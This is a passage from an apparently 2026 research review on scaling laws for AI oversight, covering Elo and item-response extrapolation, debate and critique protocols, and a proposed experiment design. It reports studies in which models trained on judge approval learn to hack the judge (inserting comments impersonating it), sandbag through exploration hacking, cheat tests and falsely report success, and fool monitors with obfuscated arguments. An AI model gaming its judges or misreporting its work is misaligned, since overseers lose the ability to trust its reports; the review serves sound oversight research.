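where σ is the logistic function from the Rasch model. A difference of 400 Elo points is therefore 2.30 logits, and one logit is about 174 points. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives another version of the same relationship. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and a player with strength 1 facing one with strength 10 wins 1 game in 11. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, with a multiplier.

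A player rated 400 points below an opponent on the same scale has a 9.1% chance of winning. In Engels and colleagues' games, this applies to game ratings, so a gap in Chatbot Arena ratings must first be converted using the fitted curves. If the adversary gains 400 Arena points and its slope is 2, its game rating rises by 800, and an overseer who started out evenly matched wins 1% of the time. If the slope is zero, as it roughly was for debaters, the overseer's chance stays at 50%.

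The Elo formula has an adversary where Rasch's has a question, so the difficulty of the question drops out. Restoring it means adding a term:

log-odds of success = overseer − adversary − difficulty of the item

Without that term, the ratings describe an average over whatever questions the experimenter used, and they give no prediction for harder ones.

Leaving out difficulty also makes slopes look too shallow. Suppose a judge wins 90% of debates on the easy half of a test and 10% on the hard half, or 50% overall. A judge who is one logit better wins 96% and 23%, or 60% overall. An Elo fit that ignores difficulty would put that improvement at 68 points, although it is 174 points on any single question. A game with a wide mix of questions would therefore show a shallower slope than a game with equally difficult ones, even if capability helped equally in both.

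Guessing flattens the debate ratings further. A judge who knows the answer to 10% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest scores 55%, while one who knows half scores 75%. The Elo formula doesn't account for guessing, so it puts these judges 156 points apart. Correcting for guessing widens the gap to 382 points. Neither correction would necessarily change the sign of a slope, but both could change its size, which matters for predictions about stronger models.

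### Beyond the strongest tested model

An error in the slope causes a prediction error that grows in proportion to the distance from the middle of the tested models. If the slope has a standard error of 0.2, this adds a standard error of 80 rating points to a prediction 400 points beyond that middle. A predicted 50% chance could then easily be anything from 39% to 61%.

| Distance from the middle of the data | Rating error (one standard error) | An even chance becomes | With a 95% interval |
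|---|---|---|---|
| 150 Arena points | 30 | 46% to 54% | 42% to 58% |
| 400 | 80 | 39% to 61% | 29% to 71% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 24% to 76% | 9% to 91% |

The slope error of 0.2 is an illustration, not a result from Engels and colleagues, but a small amount of scatter can produce it. For models spaced like their 14, which have an average Arena rating of 1227, a typical scatter of 58 rating points around a straight line gives an error of that size. Any new model will scatter around the line too, which raises the total error at 400 points from 80 to about 100. If the researcher extrapolates both the overseer and the adversary, the errors in the two slopes combine.

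These intervals assume that the line stays straight. The table compares two possible curves for an adversary. On the first, the adversary's rating rises by one point for every Arena point indefinitely. The second is the same up to an Arena rating of 1400 and flat after that. For each curve, the table shows an overseer's chances of winning if the overseer and adversary are evenly matched at 1400.

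| Adversary's Arena rating | 1200 | 1300 | 1400 | 1500 | 1600 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's chance if the line continues | 76% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 24% | 9% |
| Overseer's chance if there is a plateau at 1400 | 76% | 64% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No experiment on models rated between 1103 and 1377 could distinguish these curves, however many games the models played. A plateau above the strongest tested model adds a parameter without improving the fit, so the AIC always selects the plain line. That is reasonable for describing the data, but it isn't evidence against such a plateau. A plateau in the overseer's curve would have the opposite effect, with stronger adversaries increasingly outperforming overseers that had stopped improving.

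A slope can also change gradually. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) examines how the effort needed to bring a model's failures down to a fixed rate grows with model size. It proves that small models can give a misleading exponent when several kinds of failure contribute to the total. Suppose that in a model of size *n*, one kind takes 100√*n* units of effort to correct and another takes *n*^1.5. In small models nearly all the effort goes into the first kind, and the total grows roughly as the square root of size. By *n* = 10,000 the second kind dominates, and the total grows roughly as *n*^1.5. A researcher who measured only small models would expect the effort per unit of size to keep falling, but in larger models it rises.

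Canale also ran an experiment with a preregistered analysis on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Over the whole range, the training needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the training needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew roughly as the square root of model size (0.48). At the larger sizes, however, both local exponents rose towards 1. The experiment tested correcting models, not judging them, so it gives no estimate for oversight, but it is a real example of the exponent at the top of a range differing from the exponent over the whole range.

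General capability may also be the wrong variable to plot oversight results against. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models acting as monitors fell between 30 and 49 points short of the best achievable accuracy. The shortfall had no detectable relationship with capability (a rank correlation of 0.15), though a sample of nine models can reveal only a strong one. Telling seven of the models what to compare cut their average shortfall on this task from 41 points to 16. Similarly, in Carro and colleagues' study, the judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both began at about 85% and moved in opposite directions after a debate, although Claude Sonnet 4's change could be chance.

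### Item response scaling laws

Difficulty can go back into the prediction if researchers link item response theory to model scale. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, did this for models answering questions alone. They found that a model's ability θ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used to train it:

θ = *a* × log(computation) + *b*

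They then put the predicted θ into the two-parameter model for each question and averaged the results to get a predicted score. A single line for θ therefore gives a separate curve for each level of difficulty.

The data came from 6,612 saved versions of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. The models answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues used the models trained on five of the mixtures to estimate how difficult each question was. For each of the other 20 mixtures, they estimated the smaller models' abilities from 50 questions per benchmark and extrapolated the trend to the largest size. They then predicted which of any two mixtures would produce the better large model.

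On three benchmarks, including MMLU, the method matched the best conventional approach, which fits a curve to the average score. It beat the conventional approaches on four others. On the remaining three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no usable trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to how little the questions differ from one another. BoolQ's difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.55 for a benchmark where the method worked, and its questions were also poor at separating strong models from weak ones. The same uniformity might help explain the flat BoolQ curve in the debate game, though judging a debate and answering a question are different tasks.

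Predicting a ranking is easier than predicting a score. If every predicted score were 20 points too high, the ranking would still be correct. For oversight, the score itself matters because a developer needs to know whether a judge will catch 80% of errors or 30%.

In a more relevant test, Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easier and a harder half, estimated each model's ability from the easier half alone, and predicted its score on the harder half. The prediction errors were consistently low. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge, and ability estimates from the two sets correlated at 0.99. In a smaller experiment with 12 models, the correlation between two years of a mathematics competition was 0.80.

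However, the procedure already had difficulty estimates for the harder questions, based on answers from other models, including some as large as the ones it was predicting. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such answers, and that difficulties measured under one set of conditions may not apply under another. Someone predicting the oversight of a model stronger than any in existence would have no equally strong models on which to calibrate the questions. The experiment therefore supports using an ability estimate from easy questions to predict performance on hard ones, provided that someone has already estimated the hard ones' difficulty on the same scale.

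A method for estimating question difficulty from fewer test-takers could carry over to oversight. Truong and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, instead of only whether it was right. In a simulation with 100 questions and one difficulty value for each, two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties almost perfectly, compared with at least 64 when only right-or-wrong answers were used. The simulation optimistically used probabilities accurate to about one percentage point, and human judges' stated confidence is much less reliable. With model judges, though, an experimenter could record the probability of each verdict with little extra effort.

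### Predicting first and looking afterwards

A curve that fits the models it came from may still fail on the next one. The fair test is to fit the curve to weaker models only, write down predictions for stronger ones, and then measure the stronger ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for programs that learn to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. It fitted curves to programs trained with 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations and predicted the Elo ratings of programs trained with 10^18. The win rates implied by these predictions were off by 5.84% in one game and 6.37% in the other, in opposite directions. Elo ratings extrapolated much better than average game scores.

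That is encouraging for Elo as a unit of measurement. But the prediction extended only to ten times the largest training run in the fit, and the games' rules stayed fixed. A stronger overseen model may also change its behaviour in response to the oversight, whereas a program playing Starpilot has no incentive to do so.

Two oversight studies have data from enough models for such a test but used the data in other ways. Engels and colleagues fitted each curve to all their models and reported how closely it matched those same models. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, reported a trend across model sizes. They trained a detector to recognise deceptive responses from a model's internal activity, sent the responses it flagged to a trusted reviewer, and then used the ratings to train the model. With a detector that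 caught 99% of deceptive responses, the share of responses that were deceptive and went undetected after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

The trend also held in a second family of models, as long as the detector caught at least 80% of deceptive responses. This is encouraging for the method but doesn't contradict the less hopeful slopes in Backdoor Code. The detector reads the overseen model's internal activity, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that larger models yield better detectors. The overseer therefore improves along with the model it oversees, whereas a human judge would not. A held-out version of the study would fit the trend to the smaller Llama models, predict the figure for the 405-billion-parameter model, and only then compare the prediction with the measured 14%.

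Engels and colleagues' existing data would make a weak test, because the prediction would be too vague to refute easily. Suppose a researcher fitted the curves to the eight weakest models, with Arena ratings up to 1220, and predicted the strongest, at 1377. With the same scatter of 58 points, the slope's standard error would be about 0.55, because the eight models' ratings are so close together. The error at 1377 would be around 114 rating points, which could turn an even chance into anything from 34% to 66%. The researcher would also have to recompute the eight models' ratings without their games against the stronger six, since those games contain information about the models being predicted.

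A better test is now possible because Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, before many stronger models were released. Their published curves can serve as predictions for those models. Eight of the original 14 models have downloadable weights, so anyone can still run them and use them as anchors to put new games on the old scale. If each of the eight oversees a new adversary in 50 games, the 400 games would estimate an average win rate of 30% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The new model's general rating would also have to be put on the old scale, since Chatbot Arena ratings can shift as the competitors and voters change.

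The curve should also have to predict better than a simple baseline, which assumes the new model will do exactly as well as the strongest one already tested. In Backdoor Code the two predictions differ sharply, so testing a single much stronger adversary could show which is closer. In debate, the adversaries' curve is nearly flat and gives almost the same prediction as the baseline, so an experimenter would learn more by testing stronger judges, whose curve predicts that their ratings will keep rising.

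## What could make a fitted curve fail beyond the tested range?

The error range around a fitted curve covers scatter and uncertainty about the slope. It is valid only if stronger models go wrong in the same way as those in the experiment, and judges check them in the same way. That can stop being true if a developer trains the model against the judge, or if the judge has fixed misconceptions or makes the same mistakes as the model. It can also stop being true if the flaw in an argument takes too much work for anyone to find, or if the real task has no agreed right answer. More data from the tested range would narrow the error range without correcting the prediction for any of these problems.

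### Training against the judge

Most oversight experiments use prompted models, which have not been trained against the judge. In real use, a developer would often train the model on the judge's verdicts, which can lead the model to use a previously rare trick often.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and 2% of the wrong ones contain a phrase that makes the judge score them above all other answers. Only 0.8% of all answers contain the phrase, so a test of 100 answers would include about one. If the model instead writes ten answers to each question and submits the one the judge scores highest, 8% of the submitted answers contain the phrase. If it writes 100 answers to each question, 55% do, although neither the model's knowledge nor the judge has changed.

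Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems, with a judge model's approval as their only reward. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and did not change during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The table gives the share of *wrong* solutions that each judge accepted from the smaller model.

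| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% |

A test before training would have identified the best judge. But in that test three judges would have caught about 73% of wrong solutions, and after training they caught between 11% and 24%. Wang tried to predict such outcomes from measurements taken before training, but the result on three held-out judges was inconclusive.

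The models' own accuracy did not clearly improve in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. With OLMo-2-1B as judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded right answers instead of the judge's approval, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the training method could improve that model. The smaller model did not clearly improve even then, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve, though they probably explain its collapse. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural, because a judge's verdict on an answer it is shown need not depend on whether the answer is correct.

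Debate may slow this down. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's verdicts as the reward.) When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions.

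In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge favoured the solution less. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without ground truth would not know when to stop training.

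Prompted experiments might have made debate look less useful than it was in the 2026 study. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study found little benefit from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge, whereas in the 2026 study the main benefit emerged during training. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it shows that curves fitted to results from prompted models can be wrong in either direction.

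The benefit also depended on a word limit for the critic, and the researchers tested limits only up to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a similar failure with a Llama 3.1 8B judge. Their critic learned to denounce every solution in strong language, sometimes after first agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solutions still improved in every setup, though the results shown come from one run of each. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so a judge that rejects them all can still steer the model by rating the better ones higher.

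Wang's judges drifted towards accepting everything, while the judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment drifted towards rejecting everything. An experimenter therefore has to track how often a judge accepts right answers separately from how often it rejects wrong ones, at several points during training.

Letting the judge choose among many answers is a check that needs no training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) sampled 50 solutions per question and calculated the results if the model always submitted the judge's favourite from a given number of them. On programming questions judged without a critic, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is the warning sign. Adding a critic removed the effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference, but with only 28 questions across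 three subjects, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

This check can be expensive. Arcadia Alignment paid about $500 per question for a strong debater, with 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, while Wells and colleagues estimate $250 for a whole training run with a smaller one. The check can also miss tricks that the original model would almost never produce but could gradually learn during training. So although a fall in accuracy is a reason to worry, the lack of one is only mildly reassuring.

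Both kinds of test assume that the model is trying to win. Buhl and colleagues use the term *exploration hacking* for when a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They suggest checking for this by continuing to train one debater against a fixed copy of the other. If the fixed debater's reward drops a lot, the debaters were not using the best available play in the original contest. Unusual response patterns may also be a sign that a model is holding back.

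### Judges who are wrong every time

A judge who is right 70% of the time may be unsure about everything, or may be reliably right about most things and reliably wrong about the rest. In the first case, a majority of three independent verdicts is right 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. In the second case, a panel of any size with the same misconceptions scores 70%. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise, which more sampling can overcome, from systematic error. An experimenter who collects one verdict per judge on each question can't tell whether a judge is noisy or systematically wrong, but can find out by asking the same judge similar questions.

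Debate can turn a few misconceptions into many wrong verdicts, because a debater helps choose which claims the judge decides. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Suppose the debater can rest the case on any of 20 claims, and the judge has a firm misconception about 5% of all such claims. If the misconceptions are spread at random, there is a 64% chance that the judge has one about at least one of the 20. The judge's accuracy on randomly chosen claims would still be 95%. The experimenter should therefore also measure how far accuracy falls below that average on claims a debater has picked to exploit the judge.

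Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries of different judges could help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a jury of copies of the same model did not help. When all the judges were Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the number of voters from three to seven raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 56.3%, which could be chance. Discussion among seven copies favoured the wrong side. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges on those panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models.

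### When the judge makes the model's mistakes

A judge's misconceptions do most harm when the overseen model has them too. Judge models often work by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, as Krumdick and colleagues found. Suppose such a judge checks two-option questions, and that the overseen model is wrong on 20% of them and the judge on 30%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of the questions. With a correlation φ between their errors, the share becomes

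0.06 + φ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.183φ

The judge misses the model's error on exactly these questions.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Judge's overall accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 76% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 81% | 70% | 81% |

An experimenter who assumed independence would predict that the judge's screening raises the accuracy of the model's answers from 80% to 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, screening raises it only to 81% and discards a fifth of the answers. The experimenter couldn't detect this from the judge's overall accuracy, which is 70% in every row because the judge's verdict on a two-option question is right exactly when its own answer is.

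Some of the correlation between the judge's errors and the overseen model's errors in real data arises because both models tend to fail hard questions, which an item response model already allows for. The problem is the remaining correlation, which the experimenter can detect by checking whether both models fail the same questions more often than the item response model predicts. Repeating this check with a judge from another developer would show whether a common origin makes the remaining correlation worse.

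Shared mistakes can also make up a larger fraction of a model's errors without becoming more common. Suppose that judge and model share a misconception on 4% of questions, and that the judge catches all of the model's other errors. The judge then catches 80% of the errors when the model is wrong on 20% of questions, but only 20% of them when a better model is wrong on 5%. Most of a weak model's errors are slips the judge doesn't share, so a curve fitted to weak models would not predict this drop.

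*SLMJury* (2026) gives some idea of how much models have in common. The best of ten three-judge panels graded 89.61% of answers correctly, and the best single judge 89.55%. In the paper's formula, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

where *K* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With a ρ of 0.8, three judges are worth about 1.15 independent ones. The winning panel included two versions of the same model, Phi-4, so its members may have been unusually alike. The study compares judges with one another and so gives no figure for a judge and the model it oversees.

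Judges in Elasky and colleagues' study usually erred by accepting a wrong answer, which accounted for at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 conditions. Either shared mistakes or persuasive arguments would produce that pattern. When the judge saw no argument, it tried to work out the answer itself and sometimes rejected a right one because of its own mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

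A critic may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to show where the error is. In 2020, Barnes called this problem *obfuscated arguments*. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues explain that a debater in an ordinary debate loses by failing to point out a flaw, so the dishonest side can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

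Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and a debate has time to examine only one step. A critic who can't tell which step is false will pick it 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the judge sees a sound step and has no reason to doubt the conclusion. If an experiment used only short arguments, whose flaws the critic could always find, the judge's accuracy might not decline at all within the tested range.

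An experimenter could look for early signs by asking the critic in private how likely the answer is to be wrong, then checking whether its critique identifies a real flaw. The experimenter would count the cases where the critic correctly rates an answer as likely wrong but can't identify the flaw. If the share of these cases rises with the length of the arguments, a curve fitted to short arguments will be too optimistic.

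One of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments comes close to this. They trained a critic with the answer key, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too noisy, so this is probably not a case of obfuscation. Still, a test of the critic's own accuracy would have overestimated its value to the judge.

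*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. A *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. In the 100-step example, if the estimator gives each step an independent 99% chance of being true, it gives the whole argument only a 37% chance.

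The protocol assumes *stability*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument violates this assumption badly. If each step has a 99.5% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 61% chance of being correct, but at 98% per step it has only a 13% chance. Buhl and colleagues note that when stability fails, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. But it will seldom be useful if many important questions are unstable. Experimenters should therefore report how often the protocol gives no answer, and whether that share rises with difficulty.

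In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version of the protocol with trained language models, applied to reasoning about long texts. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they present the result as a failure of incentives.

### From checkable answers to research judgement

The tasks in nearly all these experiments have definite answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the research most important for safety consists largely of *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success, and that human judgement is systematically wrong about many of them. Its argument is conceptual, but it cites measurements in which models behaved worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

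The paper gives combining evidence as one example of a fuzzy task. Suppose ten safety tests would each clear a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about six in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that they all rest on the same mistaken assumption and fail together, the chance that all ten clear it is at least 10%. A judge might assess every test correctly and still be wrong about the combined chance by a factor of more than ten thousand, and no curve fitted to judgements of single answers would reveal that error.

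In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited kind of research judgement. They took experiments from prominent machine learning papers, wrote each up as a proposal of about 1,000 words, and made a second version with one methodological flaw, typically by changing 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder design, and earned credit only if it did so in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%.

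On the 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Based on a check by graduate students, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, so even a perfect judge might score only 90% to 93%, depending on how it answered the invalid ones. They also removed pairs that some of the models had already solved. The scores therefore measure performance on the harder pairs, and models used in the filtering are at a disadvantage against those that were not.

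Models often chose the flawed design because it looked more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. The order of the two designs also affected their choices. Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time when each order counted separately. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation of the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it could identify the flaw in one order and still choose the flawed design in the other. An item response model with one ability and one difficulty parameter can't represent this order effect, so the experimenter has to show every pair in both orders and measure it.

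*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, is closer to real research judgement because nobody planted a flaw. Models chose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In a rerun by Sarah Wang in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

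Newer models thus did far better on questions with a planted answer but no better on those that depended on expert opinion. A curve relating judgement to general capability would have predicted the first result but not the second. The human figure also limits what *TASTE* can measure, since neither proposal may be better in some pairs. To test whether results carry over to fuzzy tasks, an experimenter could include a set of them, labelled by several experts, and check whether judges' ability on the checkable items predicts their scores on this set.

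### Why a falling curve is still worth having

These threats make it much less risky to extrapolate from bad results than from good ones. Experiments usually test oversight under favourable conditions, with tasks that have answers, short arguments, and a model that hasn't been trained against the judge. If judges catch fewer errors as the model gets stronger even then, there is little reason to expect the decline to reverse under worse conditions. Arcadia Alignment chose checkable tasks for a similar reason, arguing that if debate training fails to improve accuracy on them, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzy tasks.

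When an experiment is easier than real use, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a protocol has a 50% chance of working in real use, and that the experiment passes 90% of protocols that would work and 60% of those that wouldn't. A pass then raises the chance that the protocol works from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Making the experiment harder, for instance by letting the judge's favourite answers through or by using longer arguments, reduces the number of bad protocols that pass. If only 20% of bad protocols passed, and 90% of good ones still did, a pass would raise the chance to 82%.

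A falling curve can also mislead. The experiment may have used a weaker judge than the developer would, or a protocol whose benefit appears only in training, as was largely true of debate in Kenton and colleagues' study. Faulty answer keys make judges of strong models look worse than they are. So before rejecting a protocol, the experimenter should check whether the cause of the decline would also be present in real use. If judges caught 80% of a weak model's errors, 60% of a stronger one's and 45% of the strongest one's, and none of these problems explains the decline, relying on the protocol with a still stronger model requires a specific reason to expect the trend to reverse.

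## How would a complete experiment be set up?

The design below is an illustration that nobody has run, and any number without a named source is invented. It tests the claim that when judges can rarely check an answer on their own, showing them one independent critique leads to better verdicts than open consultancy, even with a model stronger than those used to plan the experiment.

The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. A judge that accepts every answer scores 50%, as does one that tosses a coin. The experimenter decides in advance that the smallest gain worth having is five percentage points.

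The experiment oversees four models of increasing strength, and the experimenter does not use the strongest until the end. The judges are 145 people, some with a degree in the subject and some without, and three language models weaker than all four. Each person first answers 40 short open questions at about their own level, which measures their ability to within about 0.3 logits.

The two protocols are a single critique and a full proposer-critic debate, with a second copy of the overseen model as critic. The model judges cover every condition, but people judge only the critique and open consultancy because human verdicts are expensive. Debate has lower priority than the critique because Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, and because UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* reports that positive results beyond two turns have been hard to show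 even with frontier models. Including debate would test whether rebuttals start to matter on harder questions.

### Hard questions with certain answers

The experimenter needs questions whose answers are certain but which the judges can't check. Questions settled by machine-checked proofs come closest. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, a small program verifies every step of a proof, so even a very hard statement can have a certain answer. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical questions in *OpenFrontiers* that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For 85 of them, they checked a complete Lean proof or an exact certificate, such as a counterexample that a computer can verify. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110. In the illustration, the overseen model labels such a statement true or false and gives an argument for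 its answer.

Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not match the intended question. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another project, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Yao and colleagues banned placeholders, ran two independent checkers, and had AI reviewers compare each formal statement with its source.

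A Lean proof also doesn't show that a written argument for the same statement is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a proof with a wrong factorisation that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The chatbot "translated" it into a valid Lean proof with the right factorisation. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where a lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives and the closest Lean theorem needs five. The main theorem is still proved, but Lean hasn't checked that lemma as written. An experimenter can therefore use Lean to mark the answer "true" as right, but needs a mathematician to check the model's argument for it. The instructions should tell judges that they are judging the answer, or some will reject a right answer because its argument is bad.

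Published solutions can also distort the results. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 of the solved problems. Without internet access, no agent solved more than 7. With it, the best solved 27, and 167 of the 181 successes came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. A model can also have learned a solution in training. When Yao and colleagues excluded problems that a model's own developer had solved with AI, and those solved before the end of June 2026, only 15 of the 40 remained for OpenAI's models and 30 for Anthropic's. A critic that has learned the solution would make the oversight protocol look better than it is. Everyone, including the human judges, therefore works offline, and the experimenter has to check the questions again for every new model.

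Programming problems are far more plentiful, but their tests can miss a bug or fail a program that fits the task description. Elasky and colleagues found most existing benchmarks either too easy or unreliably labelled. Their debates on one of them, BigCodeBench, revealed mismatches between task descriptions and tests, and they built a corrected version. In the illustration, the experimenter compares each program with a slow but simple reference solution on thousands of random inputs. A programmer then reads every case where the strongest judges' verdicts all contradict the test results. Using problems published after the models' training data ends reduces contamination.

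Forecasts of events that happened after training ended avoid memorised answers and cover subjects closer to everyday judgement. They are a weaker test of whether a judge is right, because the outcome may have been unpredictable. If the best possible forecast gives an outcome a 70% chance, even a perfect judge will be wrong about 30% of such questions. Many questions may also depend on one event, such as an election, and anyone who can search the web may find the result. The illustration therefore keeps forecasts in a separate set and scores the probabilities judges give, not whether their verdicts were right.

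All three sources yield fewer wrong answers as models improve. The main test needs about 145 wrong answers from the strongest model, which takes about 725 hard questions if the model errs on 20% of them and 2,900 if it errs on 5%. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for datasets that resemble future alignment problems and "show flat or inverse scaling", meaning that better models do no better on them, or do worse. Stronger models would keep making errors on such a dataset, and those errors would be closer to the ones that matter. A faulty answer key can produce the same flat trend, though, so the experimenter should check the key before using the dataset.

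### Who judges what

A separate group of people calibrates the difficulty of each answer by judging it without help. Using a separate group avoids the false uplift that comes from selecting questions the judges themselves got wrong. The group judges the models' answers instead of solving the questions, because the experiment depends on how hard the answers are to check. With 27 verdicts per answer from people of about the right ability, each difficulty estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 logits, which is precise enough to sort answers into four bands but not to rank them individually. Only specialists can calibrate the hardest band, so the specialists and the judges also judge the same 40 anchor items.

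The judges' average ability is 2.2 logits below the difficulty of the hardest band. In that band, they can tell whether an answer is right about 10% of the time, and guessing on the rest brings their accuracy to 55%. To express difficulty as working time, the experimenter can also use Liu and colleagues' method, which uses models' results to estimate how long tasks take humans.

Ten people judge each answer in the main test with a critique, and ten others judge it with open consultancy. Each person judges 20 answers under each protocol, in random order, and never sees the same answer twice. Michael and colleagues couldn't assign their conditions this way. They began collecting debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and had a different mix of participants in each condition. Their partial controls supported the result, but random assignment would have removed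 the remaining doubt.

Half of the answers in each band are right and half are wrong, and the overseen model wrote all of them. This even split gives equally precise estimates of judges' accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, but judges would see a different mix in practice. The experimenter therefore also reports overall accuracy at the model's natural error rate, weighting the two rates by how often the model is right and wrong. Judges who see many wrong answers may become more suspicious, so another group judges a natural mix to test whether the rates change.

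Two further checks test whether the experiment's measurements work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. Here, the null test splits the open-consultancy judges into two random groups, whose scores should differ only by chance. For the positive control, some judges receive a correct worked solution and should do much better. If they don't, they may not be paying attention, or the answer key may be wrong.

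UK AISI also asks for experiments on how small changes to the input affect oversight protocols. The model judges therefore see a tenth of the questions in two different wordings.

### The baselines

The table gives the expected scores on the hardest band if the overseen model is right 80% of the time and judges can check 10% of its answers themselves.

| Baseline | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at the natural error rate | What beating it shows |
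|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, seeing the answer but no argument | 55% | 55% | The help improves the judge's verdicts |
| Model alone, with every answer accepted | 50% | 80% | The judge adds something to the model |
| Answer-or-defer | 55% | 82% | The judge does more than combine existing knowledge with trust |
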